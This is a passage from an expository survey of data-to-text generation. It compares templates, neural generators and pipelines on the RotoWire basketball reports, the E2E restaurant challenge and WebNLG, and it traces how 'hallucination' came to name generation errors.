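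One can estimate the omission's effect from the closing sentence, which makes four claims by giving an opponent and a venue for each team. If these counted as four wrong facts, the template's precision would fall from 99.3 to about 92 per cent. The neural models had learned to end their reports in the same way, and Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, found that such guesses were usually wrong. Four more wrong facts would reduce conditional copy's precision from 71.8 to about 59 per cent, leaving the template ahead.

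The neural models and the template both got this fault from human writers, who habitually look ahead to the next game. The fault is much easier to fix in the template, because a developer can delete one line, as Wang did.

### Adding a content plan

Puduppully and colleagues kept the data and the copying mechanism but divided the work between two networks. The first selects records from the tables, one after another, and the resulting list is the content plan. For a report on a Celtics victory over the Indiana Pacers, such a plan begins with the names and scores of the two teams (105 and 99), and later reaches Isaiah Thomas with 23 points and 5 assists. The second network reads only the plan and writes the report from it. If *r* stands for the records, *z* for the plan and *y* for the text, the model computes

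p(y, z | r) = p(z | r) · p(y | r, z)

At each step of the plan, the softmax runs over the game's records rather than a vocabulary, so the plan may include poorly chosen records but not false ones. The second network still has an open vocabulary, so it can add to the plan or garble it. But its task is easier because it copies from a few dozen records instead of 628.

A gate also adjusts each record's vector based on the other records before selection starts. For instance, if a player scored many points, their rebounds are more likely to be worth mentioning.

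Training needs an example plan for every report, and nobody had written any, so Puduppully and colleagues ran the extractor over the human-written reports and listed the facts in the order it found them. They describe the model as trained end to end because one training objective covers both networks, but its explicit plan makes it a pipeline with two neural steps.

The results on the corrected test data, with the corrected extractor, were as follows. The last two columns come from crowd workers, who judged four sentences from each of 30 games:

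| | Precision (%) | Correct facts per report | BLEU | Supported facts per sentence | Contradicted facts per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 99.94 | 54.2 | 8.46 | 6.98 | 0.21 |
| Best model of 2017 | 74.80 | 23.7 | 14.19 | 3.19 | 1.09 |
| With content plan | 87.47 | 34.3 | 16.50 | 4.90 | 0.90 |
| Human writers | | | | 2.98 | 0.28 |

The workers' counts agree well with the extractor's. Of the facts they judged either supported or contradicted, 75 per cent were supported for the older model and 84 per cent for the planning model. The measure therefore seems reliable for the facts it covers, but both it and the workers' task left out claims that the tables neither support nor contradict, such as a claim about the next game.

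Contradicted facts per sentence fell from 1.09 to 0.90, a smaller improvement than the one in precision, because the planning model also put more facts into each sentence. Puduppully and colleagues report that both neural systems had significantly more contradicted facts than the template or the human writers, but they do not report a significant difference between the two neural systems.

They also tested the parts separately on the development data. Precision was 75.1 per cent for their own version of conditional copy, 80.6 with only the gate, 84.9 with only the plan, and 87.5 with both. When they replaced the predicted plan with the one extracted from the human-written report, precision rose only to 89.2. Even when a human writer had chosen the facts, about one extracted fact in nine was wrong. A few of these errors will be the extractor's, and the rest must have occurred when the second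 network turned correct records into sentences.

*Data-to-text Generation with Entity Modeling* (2019) presents a network that also reduced errors, but without an explicit plan. It keeps a separate memory for each player and team and updates it while writing. Human raters found about as many contradicted facts in its reports as in those of the planning model. In a recount in *Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, its precision was 91.7 per cent, against 87.6 for the planning model, but it expressed fewer facts.

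The planning model's printed reports still contain striking errors. Its report on the Warriors game includes the clause "the Warriors (6–6) were able to pull away", which gives the winners the Celtics' record. The same report credits the Celtics other than Thomas and Avery Bradley with just seven points combined, although Terry Rozier alone had 11. The report on the Wizards' victory over the Denver Nuggets lists the Nuggets' next game as a home game against the Denver Nuggets. The extractor should catch the wrong win-loss record but not the other two errors, because the seven points are a sum over several rows, which is not one of its 39 types, and the fixture contains no number.

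## The restaurant description challenge, 2017 to 2018

The E2E NLG Challenge, the source of the Cotto input, was a wider test than the basketball study, in which one team compared its own networks with a deliberately crude template. Any team could enter the challenge with any kind of generator. Dušek and colleagues received 62 submissions from 17 institutions in 11 countries, about a third of them from industry. Fourteen teams put forward 20 main systems, and the organisers compared these and their own baseline, TGEN, in detail.

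### The data

The data contains 51,426 pairs of an input and a reference text, with 6,039 distinct inputs. Crowd workers wrote the texts for two cents a page. For about a fifth of the data, they saw icons on a map instead of a list of slots. In a trial, people who read "family friendly" in a list tended to copy it, while the icons led to freer wording such as "caters for everyone". But the difference between a restaurant and a pub is hard to draw, and workers who saw icons often left out the venue type.

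The instructions asked workers to mention every slot, but workers were not penalised for skipping one. When the organisers read 50 pairs, they found 30 texts that matched their inputs, 11 with something missing and 9 with something added. In 50 pairs from the older San Francisco restaurant data, they found three additions and no omissions. Mille and Dasiopoulou, in *FORGe at E2E 2017*, give an example of a noisy pair in which the input describes a moderately priced pub called Strada with English food and an average rating. The worker's text calls it a restaurant, leaves out the price, the rating and the kind of food, and adds "the best food in town".

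The organisers hoped that having about eight texts per input would let the systems average out such noise. They later published a cleaned version of the data. The test set has 630 inputs, none of which occurs in the training data, even ignoring restaurant names. The test inputs also have more slots, averaging 6.91 against 5.52 in training.

### The entries

Twelve of the 20 entries were encoder-decoder networks like TGEN. Two more, ZHAW1 and ZHAW2, were recurrent networks with the slot-tracking gate of the SC-LSTM. Sheff1 also learned from the data, but it used linear classifiers instead of a neural network, first to choose the next slot to express and then to choose the words for it. DANGNT and FORGE1 used rules, and TUDA, TR2 and FORGE3 filled in templates.

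Puzikov and Gurevych (*E2E NLG Challenge*, 2018) wrote TUDA in a few hours at the Technical University of Darmstadt. They noticed that most training texts mention the slots in a similar order, and turned this order into one general template. The first sentence gives the name, family-friendliness, venue type, food and price, the second gives the customer rating, and the third gives the area and the landmark. Each piece of the template belongs to one slot, and rules include only the pieces whose slots are in the input. A few more rules improve the phrasing of particular values, for example "a customer rating of 3 out of 5", and a last step corrects articles and punctuation.

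Puzikov and Gurevych had also built a neural generator, without a reranker. On the development data it had a BLEU score of 0.713, compared with 0.693 for TGEN and 0.605 for the template. They then read the outputs of all three systems for 100 inputs and counted 49 cases of dropped content in their own network's texts, 9 in TGEN's and none in the template's. Each network also produced four wrong values, while the template produced none, and they submitted the template.

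### Coverage of the input

To measure accuracy, Dušek and colleagues ran a matching script over the outputs, of the kind used for slot error rate. A text is fully correct here if the script finds every slot of the input and no others. The table gives the percentages for 14 of the 21 systems:

| System | Design | Control of content | Fully correct | Only additions | Only omissions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
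| TUDA | Hand-written templates | Built in | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sheff1 | Linear classifiers | Chooses each slot | 93 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Gong | Neural | Reranker | 92 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| FORGE1 | Grammar rules | Built in | 92 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Slug | Neural | Reranker | 91 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| TGEN | Neural | Reranker | 79 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| TR2 | Templates from training texts | Built in | 66 | 6 | 23 | 5 |
| Harv | Neural | Reranker | 54 | 2 | 30 | 14 |
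| Adapt | Neural | None | 50 | 3 | 36 | 10 |
| TR1 | Neural | None | 48 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| FORGE3 | Templates from training texts | Built in | 41 | 0 | 55 | 3 |
| Zhang | Neural | Through attention | 27 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| Chen | Neural | Through attention | 11 | 0 | 88 | 1 |
| Sheff2 | Neural | None | 5 | 0 | 88 | 6 |

Whether a system is neural explains little of the variation in this table. Neural systems take the last three places, but Gong and Slug are level with FORGE1, which uses grammar rules. The larger gap is between encoder-decoder networks with and without a reranker. On average, 75 per cent of texts were fully correct for the eight networks with a reranker, including TGEN, and 28 per cent for the five without one. Harv, the weakest network with a reranker, is still ahead of Adapt, the strongest without one. The five rule and template systems average 77 per cent, hardly more than the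 networks with rerankers.

Two of the five networks without a reranker had some control over content. Zhang's training penalised the network if the attention on any part of the input did not add up to about 1 over the whole text. Chen's decoder received a running total of its past attention. Both did worse than Adapt and TR1, which had no such mechanism. High attention on a slot does not guarantee that the right words follow. A reranker examines the finished sentence, as Slug's did by looking for words and phrases that express each slot, using lists from the training data and a dictionary of synonyms. Harv's reranker used only sums of attention weights, which may be why it did worst of the eight.

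Some systems also did well without a reranker. ZHAW2, which used only the SC-LSTM gate, was fully correct in 76 per cent of texts, and ZHAW1, which used the same gate and a reranker, in 70 per cent. Sheff1 had no reranker either, but it chose the next slot explicitly, which makes it more like a pipeline than like the other learned systems. An intermediate step is not enough, however. Adapt also worked in two steps, but its first step picked interesting words for the text to include, and nothing in it kept track of the slots.

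Dušek and colleagues caution that their comparisons are not strictly controlled, because the systems differ in several ways at once. For example, the Chen and Zhang systems also used no placeholders for names, and teams selected or rearranged the training data differently. Three of the eight networks with rerankers (Gong, TNT1 and TNT2) were modified versions of TGEN, so they are not independent evidence. The best evidence that the reranker matters is the later experiment with TGEN alone, in which removing the reranker nearly quadrupled the slot error rate.

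### Omissions and additions

The script found omissions far more often than invented content. Averaged over all 21 systems, about 33 per cent of texts had an omission and 5 per cent had an addition. Texts with both are counted in each figure. In *A surprisingly effective out-of-the-box char2char model*, Agarwal and Dymetman (2017) had already identified omissions as the main drawback of a network that generates text character by character.

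The worst systems wrote too little. Texts by Chen and Sheff2 averaged 16 and 17 words, counting punctuation, while the human-written texts for the same inputs averaged 24. In *The E2E NLG Challenge*, Smiley, Davoodi and colleagues (2018) show an output from TR1, their neural entry, for a cheap French restaurant by the river. The input supports everything in the output, which gives the name, the landmark and the fact that families are welcome. But a customer would learn little from it because it leaves out the food, the price and the area.

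However, the test inputs themselves offer more chances for omissions than for additions. The average input fills 6.91 of the eight attributes and leaves 1.09 blank, so a generator has about six times as many chances to omit a value as to invent one. The ratio in the script's counts is similar, though the comparison is rough because the script counts texts, and a text that drops three slots counts once. An input like Cotto's, with five blanks, leaves far more room for additions than the typical test input.

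The table also has no column for wrong values. If a text describes a coffee shop as a pub, it omits one value and adds another, so it probably counts under "both". In the hand count by Puzikov and Gurevych, TGEN had four wrong values and nine omissions, a much less lopsided result. The script could not detect inventions outside the eight attributes, such as a claim that a restaurant has the best food in town.

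Dušek and colleagues observe that systems with fewer additions tend to have more omissions. Zhang and TR1 fit this pattern, with no additions by the script's count. Length partly explains it, because a shorter text contains fewer claims that could be wrong. There were exceptions, as TUDA had no additions or omissions and Sheff1 had few of either.

### Templates from noisy texts

Only 41 per cent of FORGE3's texts were fully correct, a surprisingly low share for a template system. The organisers suspected noise in the training texts.

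Mille and Dasiopoulou, who built the system, instead attribute most of its errors to a mix-up in which they submitted a trial version that inserted the price and food values wrongly. One of that version's texts includes the phrase "restaurant serving English", and another includes "More than £30 Chinese food". To make the templates, they picked between two and nine suitable texts by hand for each of the 108 combinations of slots in the training data and replaced the values with gaps, which gave 797 templates. They skipped unsuitable texts and edited others, which should have removed much of the noise.

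The mix-up fits the figures somewhat better. If the templates had copied the noise in the training texts, one would expect additions as well as omissions, since the organisers' sample of those texts contained the two in nearly equal numbers. The script found only omissions in 55 per cent of FORGE3's texts and only additions in none. A pattern that looks for "English food" could easily miss "serving English" and report an omission. The 41 per cent is therefore weak evidence about noisy data and better evidence of an ordinary weakness of pipelines, where one mistake in the code can spoil hundreds of texts.

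TR2, the template system by Smiley and colleagues, is a clearer example of noise in the training texts reaching the output. A program replaced the input's values in each training text with placeholders, then compared the number of placeholders with the number of slots. If a text left out the price, it was one placeholder short and the program discarded it. The program discarded about 45 per cent of the training sentences in this way. But if a worker had written "cheap" for a restaurant with no price slot, there was no value to replace, so "cheap" stayed in the template as ordinary text and the counts still matched. The check could therefore catch omissions but not additions, and TR2 could state things that the input did not contain, even though its templates were explicit and selected by the input. By the script's count, 6 per cent of TR2's texts had additions and no omissions, the highest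 figure for any of the 21 systems.

### The script and the crowd workers

The organisers also asked crowd workers to mark missing and added information in the outputs. The two sets of results, again in per cent, differ a good deal:

| System | Fully correct, script | Fully correct, workers | Only additions, script | Only additions, workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUDA | 100 | 74 | 0 | 19 |
| Gong | 92 | 74 | 4 | 6 |
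| Slug | 91 | 74 | 1 | 8 |
| TR2 | 66 | 73 | 6 | 10 |
| FORGE3 | 41 | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Chen | 11 | 27 | 0 | 10 |
| Sheff2 | 5 | 26 | 0 | 9 |

The biggest disagreement about additions concerns TUDA. Workers marked a fifth of its texts as containing invented information, which is hard to believe because each piece of its template depends on a slot. Puzikov and Gurevych found no errors in their 100 outputs, although additions were not among the categories they listed. Dušek and colleagues did not check the workers' answers and expected some noise. For each of the other 20 systems, whatever the design, workers reported additions in 6 to 12 per cent of texts, which looks more like a steady rate of misjudgement than a property of the generators. It is unclear why TUDA's rate is so much higher. Its texts were the longest, at 31 words on average, and perhaps this gave hurried workers more to misread.

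Random misjudgements would also explain why the workers' totals are less extreme at both ends. They would lower the score of a nearly perfect system, and they would raise the score of a very poor one because some faulty texts would pass.

The script has the opposite problem, because its results depend on wording. After replacing the restaurant names, the organisers counted only 57 different words in all of TUDA's outputs, compared with 399 in TR2's, and they concede that this small vocabulary partly explains TUDA's perfect score. When Smiley and colleagues looked closely at 25 outputs from their two entries, every TR2 text had all the slots, and one had something extra. If the script's 28 per cent omission rate for TR2 were correct, they should have seen several texts with omissions. The script's patterns probably missed unusual phrasing. In the later hand check, the script misjudged about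 a fifth of the human-written texts, and TR2's templates came from texts like those.

Neither count is therefore a gold standard, and small differences between systems mean little in either. But in both counts, the five networks without a reranker ranked at or near the bottom. They ranked below all the other systems in the workers' count, and only FORGE3 ranked among them in the script's count.

### Naturalness and quality

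For the official ranking, workers compared five outputs for the same input. To judge naturalness, they saw only the texts and decided whether a native speaker could have written them. To judge overall quality they saw the input as well, and the question covered grammar, fluency and adequacy together. The organisers split each set of five into ten pairs and ranked the systems with TrueSkill, an algorithm first used to rate players of video games. They ran it 200 times on random samples of the pairs, which gave each system a range of likely ranks out of 21:

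| System | Naturalness | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Slug | 2–3 | 1 |
| TUDA | 5–10 | 2–4 |
| Gong | 9–12 | 2–5 |
| TGEN | 4–8 | 3–6 |
| FORGE1 | 18–19 | 10–14 |
| TR2 | 20–21 | 15–16 |
| FORGE3 | 20–21 | 15–16 |
| TR1 | 13–16 | 17–19 |
| Chen | 2–4 | 20–21 |
| Sheff2 | 1 | 20–21 |

Sheff2 came first for naturalness but shared last place for quality. Most of its texts left something out, though a reader who saw only the texts had no reason to suspect this. The five networks without a reranker took the last five places for quality. Slug did very well on both measures, and Dušek and colleagues declared it the overall winner.

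The quality ranking reflects more than accuracy. One input described The Cricketers as a low-rated restaurant that is not family-friendly. Slug-alt, a variant of Slug, called it "a family-friendly restaurant that is not family-friendly". The worker who scored this set still ranked that text above two complete and consistent ones, by FORGE1 and TUDA, presumably because those were stiffer. BLEU was a worse guide to accuracy. TR1 had a BLEU score of 0.634 and FORGE1 only 0.421, although FORGE1 ranked higher for quality and, by the script's count, was fully correct almost twice as often. For every system, BLEU's correlation with the workers' quality scores was below 0.2.

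In *Does Deep Learning Prefer Readability over Accuracy*, Reiter (2019) suspects that end-to-end generators trade accuracy for fluency because they decide what to say and how to say it at the same time. In a pipeline these are mostly separate steps, so a developer can improve one without harming the other. Sheff2 fits Reiter's explanation well. Slug does not contradict it, because its reranker is a separate step that checks content after the network has written the candidates. Users may not want to trade accuracy for fluency. Reiter reports that in an earlier evaluation of weather forecasts, people sometimes found one forecast more readable and the other more accurate. In those cases, they judged the accurate one more appropriate overall 55 per cent of the time, and the readable one 18 per cent.

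Reiter also doubts that reranking would work as well outside such simple domains. A script can look for eight attributes in a short restaurant description, but BabyTalk, which generated reports on babies in intensive care, had to describe hours of medical data. He thinks it might be easier to build an accurate report of that kind from the data than to check one that a network wrote.

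## How "hallucination" came to name a fault of neural generators

The oldest known use of "hallucination" for a fault in text processing concerns FRUMP, a news summariser from the 1970s with hand-written rules. FRUMP stored outlines of typical stories. In *Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers* (1982), Tait explained that programs of this kind check whether a text follows one of their outlines. In an invented example, a report on a scandal that "shook the capital" might match the outline for earthquakes, and the summary would then report an earthquake.

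Tait's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, called this the "hallucination of matches", according to *Why "Hallucination"?* (Pearson, 2024), a history of the word. Tait objected mainly that FRUMP gave no sign of having trouble with a text, and thought that producing nothing would probably be better. The thesis presents an alternative called Scrabble, which can treat a text as having several topics and includes unexpected material in the summary. In FRUMP, an early step chose the wrong outline and later steps turned it into a false statement, which is how errors usually spread in a pipeline.

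### Useful hallucinations

In image processing, "hallucination" had a favourable meaning. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) set out to clean up images of fingerprints. According to Pearson, the first stage of the method was a network that produced clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input, and Mjolsness called this stage "hallucination". The next stage modified the network so that, given a real, smudged print, it produced a similar but clean one.

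Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used the word similarly in *Hallucinating Faces* (1999), a paper on enlarging small pictures of faces. A larger picture needs pixels that the small one doesn't contain, and their algorithm filled these in based on what faces generally look like. All the added detail is hallucinated, whether or not it matches the real person, and adding it is the program's purpose.

Some histories of the term report that researchers in statistical machine translation, the approach that came before neural networks, already used it for a failure in the 2000s. They cite work by Deng and Byrne, but the conference version of that work doesn't bear this out. Deng and Byrne (2005), in *HMM Word and Phrase Alignment for Statistical Machine Translation*, wanted to find out which phrases in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation. Some phrases have no counterpart. The "do"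 in "Do you smoke?", for example, corresponds to nothing in the French "Fumez-vous ?" Their model therefore has a "hallucination" variable *h* for each phrase:

h = 1: the phrase translates a word of the source sentence

h = 0: the phrase comes from an empty word, NULL

Every phrase has the same probability of being an insertion of this kind. The variable describes a normal feature of correct human translations, and the model needs it to align them.

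Irvine and Callison-Burch (2014) recommended hallucination in *Hallucinating Phrase Translations for Low Resource MT*. They had only 2,000 sentence pairs for each language, too few to learn many phrases, so their program made up phrase translations by combining translations of single words. For the Spanish *la casa linda*, it produced "the pretty house" and "house and handsome". On average it generated 7,986 English candidates for each two-word Spanish phrase, most of them wrong. After a classifier removed the worst, the rest significantly improved translation from Spanish and Hindi.

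The word "hallucination" predates neural text generators, and before 2015 it often referred to something researchers wanted. The translation papers are weak evidence for an older tradition of using it for errors. Tait's thesis is much better evidence, but it concerns misreading an input text.

### From neural translation and captions to data-to-text

In 2015 Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI later that year, wrote a blog post about recurrent networks that generate text one character at a time. He described how they "hallucinate" things like plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. Ben Zimmer, a language columnist at *The Wall Street Journal*, traced the current usage to this post and to a 2018 paper on translation by researchers working with Google. Pearson rejects this account because of the older examples. Those examples show that Karpathy didn't coin the word, but they don't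 show where the researchers of 2017 and 2018 got it, and his widely read post remains a plausible source.

Researchers in neural translation recognised the fault before they had settled on the name. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), an early comparison with statistical systems by Koehn and Knowles (2017) found that neural systems tended to "sacrifice adequacy for the sake of fluency", especially on unfamiliar kinds of text, but did not use the word "hallucination". *Synthetic Fluency* (2025), a study of made-up Irish words in machine translations, nevertheless credits Koehn and Knowles with recognising hallucination. The Google paper, by Lee and colleagues, did use the word, for cases in which a small change to the source sentence produced a translation almost unrelated to it.

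Translation researchers have mostly kept to this narrow sense. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) treats hallucinations as extreme translation errors and says they are rare when the input is clean. Hallucinations here include translations with little or no relation to the source, and inadequate translations that repeat the same words and phrases. A translation that gets one name wrong would not normally count.

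Image captioning used a lower threshold. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, applied the word to any object that a caption mentions and the picture does not show. Their measure, CHAIR, looks for the names of objects in the caption and compares them with a list of the objects in the picture:

CHAIR = objects mentioned but absent / all objects mentioned

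If a caption mentions a man, a table and a laptop, and only the laptop is missing from the picture, the CHAIR score is one third. A second version gives the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. Like the precision measure for basketball reports, CHAIR ignores omissions, and it can only check the kinds of object on its list.

This sense carries over easily to data-to-text generation, where the input is a record instead of a picture. Developers of the first neural generators had described errors as missing, redundant or incorrect information. In 2017 Wiseman and colleagues called the Rockets' "home crowd" hallucinated, and in 2018 Reed and colleagues made hallucinations a separate term in the slot error rate.

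In November 2018, hallucination came up several times at INLG, the international conference on natural language generation. One talk, on the restaurant challenge, included the three faulty sentences about Cotto. Reiter wrote his blog post shortly afterwards. He wrote that hallucination was well known in neural image captioning, citing Rohrbach and colleagues, and that the conference papers suggested it affected other neural generation tasks too. He added that it "is much less of a problem in rule-based NLG systems". He gave no figures for this, and the post is a short conference report, not a comparison of systems.

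Reiter's post also raised a puzzle about translation. BLEU does not distinguish a paraphrase from a falsehood, yet its scores agree fairly well with human judgements of translations. Reiter concluded that either neural translation systems did not hallucinate or their users did not mind much, and found both possibilities surprising. Two readers disputed the first. One, who lived in Denmark, reported that Google's translations kept changing prices in Danish kroner to Swedish or Norwegian kroner, or even dollars, and that Facebook's had replaced composers' names in concert programmes. The other, whose initials are PXT, had entered "you are such a pxt" and got the Chinese for "you are such a friend".

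Part of the puzzle comes from the two thresholds. A wrong currency is a hallucination by Reiter's definition, since the text states something that the input does not, but translation researchers would usually call it an ordinary mistranslation. Reiter preferred another explanation, which a reader had suggested in a comment. Such errors might be rare but very bad, and would then hardly affect BLEU, an average over many sentences.

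Over the following year the word became common in arguments about the design of generators. Castro Ferreira and colleagues used it in 2019 to describe the outputs of their end-to-end systems, which they compared with neural pipelines. In a post that September, Reiter wrote that he was "shocked" that many neural researchers seemed not to care about the factual mistakes and hallucinations in their texts. By April 2020 he was stressing that accuracy involves more than single facts, because a text can also mislead through its choice of words or what readers infer from the context.

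### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguished two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents information in the source document, while an extrinsic one adds information that the reader cannot infer from it. An extrinsic hallucination can be true, as when an article names a company's chief executive but not her age, and the summary gives her correct age.

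Ji and colleagues extended these terms to many other tasks. They defined an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as output that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For restaurant descriptions, the terms correspond roughly to wrong values and additions, respectively, and neither term covers omissions.

Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, argues that researchers do not quite know what they are measuring, even in a task this simple. He compares the definitions of Ji and colleagues with two others. Dušek and Kasner (2020) use logical consequence. A text contains a hallucination if it does not follow from the input, and an omission if the input does not follow from the text. Thomson and Reiter's error scheme for basketball reports sorts errors by the kind of expression that is wrong, such as a number, name or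 word.

Van Deemter then combines the two definitions that rest on logic. He asks whether the input implies the output, whether the output implies the input, and, if neither is the case, whether they contradict each other. This gives five possible results:

- Input and output imply each other, so they match.
- Only the input implies the output, so the output is too weak.
- Only the output implies the input, so the output is too strong.
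- Neither implies the other, but both could be true.
- They contradict each other.

The three sentences about Cotto come out as follows:

| | TGEN: adds a low price range | Gong: "a place" | Sheff2: "a pub" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the input imply the text? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the text imply the input? | Yes | No | No |
| Dušek and Kasner | Hallucination | Omission | Hallucination and omission |
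| Ji and colleagues | Extrinsic hallucination | No category | Intrinsic hallucination |
| Van Deemter | Too strong | Too weak | Contradiction |

The last column is right only if a pub cannot also be a coffee shop. Otherwise, Sheff2's sentence would be independent of the input, and Ji and colleagues would have to call it extrinsic. The restaurant data contains no such rule, and crowd workers had trouble telling venue types apart, so even this apparently clear case depends on knowledge from outside the input.

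A fourth sentence, "Cotto is a cheap place near The Bakers", shows why van Deemter wanted finer categories. It omits the venue type and adds a price, but it contradicts nothing. Dušek and Kasner's definitions group it with the pub sentence, while those of Ji and colleagues group it with TGEN's sentence. Van Deemter's scheme gives it its own category, which matters if a contradiction is more dangerous to a reader than an unsupported detail.

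The scheme has gaps too, and van Deemter lists several. It doesn't measure how much a text adds or omits. "The cat is on the mat" would fall into the same category as the cheap place near The Bakers, since classical logic doesn't represent what a text is about. A checker must also handle vague words and metaphors. If the input gives a temperature above 22 degrees, it is debatable whether "a warm day" follows, and a checker that took "wall-to-wall sunshine" literally would wrongly flag the walls as invented content.

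The scheme also applies in full only when the text must express everything in the input. This is true of Cotto but not of a basketball game with 628 records, where any readable report would count as too weak. One could still check whether the records imply the report, but testing for omissions would require a list of the facts that matter.

Van Deemter and his colleagues also tried the scheme on advertisements, some of which praised a place's "amazing atmosphere". Nothing in the input supported this, but they encouraged their annotators to accept it because an unhappy customer could hardly prove it false in court. Van Deemter acknowledges that annotators are then judging whether the text is true rather than whether it follows from the input.

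### From unsupported to false

A chatbot's answer can often be judged only by whether it is true. If someone asks who won a prize and supplies no document, there is no input from which the answer could follow. Meta described hallucinations as "confident statements that are not true" when it released the chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made this the everyday meaning, and the Cambridge dictionary added an AI sense of the word in 2023. The newer meaning had already existed alongside the other for years, since Karpathy's made-up web addresses were errors of the same kind.

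The same answer can be a hallucination under one meaning and not under the other. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. A model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might accept it as true. A claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is therefore hard to interpret without the standard of comparison. The word has also spread to the actions of AI agents, such as steps that don't fit the instructions or the state of a computer system.

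Liu and colleagues propose a common definition in which everyone must state the standard. An evaluation first specifies a reference world, which may be the input, a database or the real world, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. A function *T* then labels each claim *c* in the response to an input *x* as true, false or unknown, and

the response hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c

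The formula settles the Holmes case once the evaluator has decided whether the passage or the real world takes priority. It works less well for additions. If the reference world is the Cotto record, Sheff2's description of Cotto as a pub is false, assuming again that a pub is not a coffee shop. But the truth of TGEN's claim about a low price range is unknown, because the record doesn't mention prices, so TGEN's sentence would not count as a hallucination, although it is a standard example of one in data-to-text generation.

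An evaluator could avoid this by declaring the record complete, as Liu and colleagues do with the news article in one of their examples. But an empty price slot only means that nobody has entered a price range, and Cotto may still have one. Liu and colleagues' example of an imaginary country, Freedonia, has the same difficulty. They label a made-up capital as false but a made-up population of two million as unknown, so the population figure would not count as a hallucination. For data-to-text systems, a definition has to treat unknown claims as errors too, or it will miss most additions.

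Other writers want to drop the word. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, even metaphorically, because the human mind is the wrong model for their mistakes. Annette Gerstenberg, in her history of the term, calls its use for AI texts misleading and potentially stigmatizing, according to the University of Potsdam's *Towards a critical examination of the term hallucination* (2025). In June 2026 Emily Bender and Nanna Inie suggested "undesirable output" instead. That term avoids the comparison with a mind, but it would cover a clumsy sentence or an omission as well as an invented price.

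Pearson objects that "hallucination" makes errors sound like exceptions in a system that normally reports reality, when the same process produces both correct and false sentences. The older sense from image processing, in which the whole output is hallucinated, would be more accurate. This describes fairly how a decoder works, but it doesn't help someone who has to count errors. It also fits a chatbot answering from memory better than a system that generates restaurant descriptions, which learns from its training pairs to follow the input most of the time.

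### Hallucinations and bugs

If a hand-written rule described every coffee shop as cheap, most programmers would call that a bug. When TGEN adds an unsupported low price range to its description of Cotto, researchers call it a hallucination, although both errors mislead customers equally. Hallucination may therefore be associated with neural networks partly because of what people call the errors, and not only because of how often they occur.

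The definitions do not support such a distinction. Tait used the word for a rule-based program, and van Deemter points out that a system's architecture does not matter for classifying its errors. He also observes that people who evaluate rule-based generators sometimes assume the generated texts are true. Researchers did this with the basketball template, describing it as always faithful to the input even though its texts included invented fixtures.

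The restaurant challenge has similar cases. Statements in TR2's template output that were not in the input were attributed to noise in the training texts, and FORGE3's developers said its faulty phrases came from submitting the wrong version. These explanations may well be correct. But noisy training texts can also lead a neural network to invent a price, which is then called a "hallucination". By the organisers' script, 11 per cent of TR2's texts contained an addition, compared with 5 per cent of TGEN's. A check of 25 texts by TR2's developers suggests that the script overcounted TR2's errors, but even so, the template system has no clear advantage over TGEN.

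Different names are partly justified because the errors need different repairs. A developer can correct a faulty rule, but no single line of code produces "pub" in Sheff2's sentence, and retraining the network may remove that error and introduce another. The distinction does harm when researchers count hallucinations in one kind of system but not the equivalent bugs in the other.

Counting by the text alone would narrow the gap in some comparisons but not close it. TUDA's hand-written template was still far more accurate than its developers' own neural generator, and the basketball template stays well ahead of the neural models of 2017 even with the invented fixtures counted. Reiter's remark about rule-based systems is therefore well supported for carefully written rules in a limited domain, but much less so for templates that a program extracts from noisy texts. He was contrasting rules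 with neural networks, which leaves open whether a neural pipeline would hallucinate less than an end-to-end network.

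## The same networks with and without intermediate steps, 2019 to 2022

The restaurant challenge could not isolate the effect of intermediate steps because its entries differed in too many other ways. In a 2019 paper that also helped spread the word "hallucination", Castro Ferreira and colleagues tested this effect more directly. They used two types of network, the GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM) and the transformer. They used each type once to turn the input straight into text and once to carry out the steps of a pipeline.

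### WebNLG

Their data came from WebNLG, a collection of facts from DBpedia, which is a database extracted from Wikipedia, with descriptions by crowd workers. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a predicate and an object. One input has three of them:

`(A.C. Cesena, manager, Massimo Drago)`

`(Massimo Drago, club, S.S.D. Potenza Calcio)`

`(Massimo Drago, club, Calcio Catania)`

WebNLG has 25,298 texts for 9,674 inputs of up to seven triples. As with the Cotto input, the text has to express everything in the input. WebNLG has more than 300 predicates in 15 domains, while the restaurant data has only eight attributes. Ten of the domains, such as airports, food and astronauts, occur in the training data. The other five, which include artists and politicians, occur only in the test set, so a generator has to describe some relations that have no examples in its training data.

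### Five steps or one

The pipeline follows the steps shown for Cotto, except that it does not choose the content. The first network puts the predicates in order, for instance `club club manager`, and the program looks up the matching triples in the input. Three more networks divide the triples into sentences, write the template and fill its gaps. The program handles the grammar with rules it extracts from the training texts. Castro Ferreira and colleagues trained the four networks on a version of WebNLG with an annotated order, sentence division and template for each text. The end-to-end networks learned only from the triples and the finished texts.

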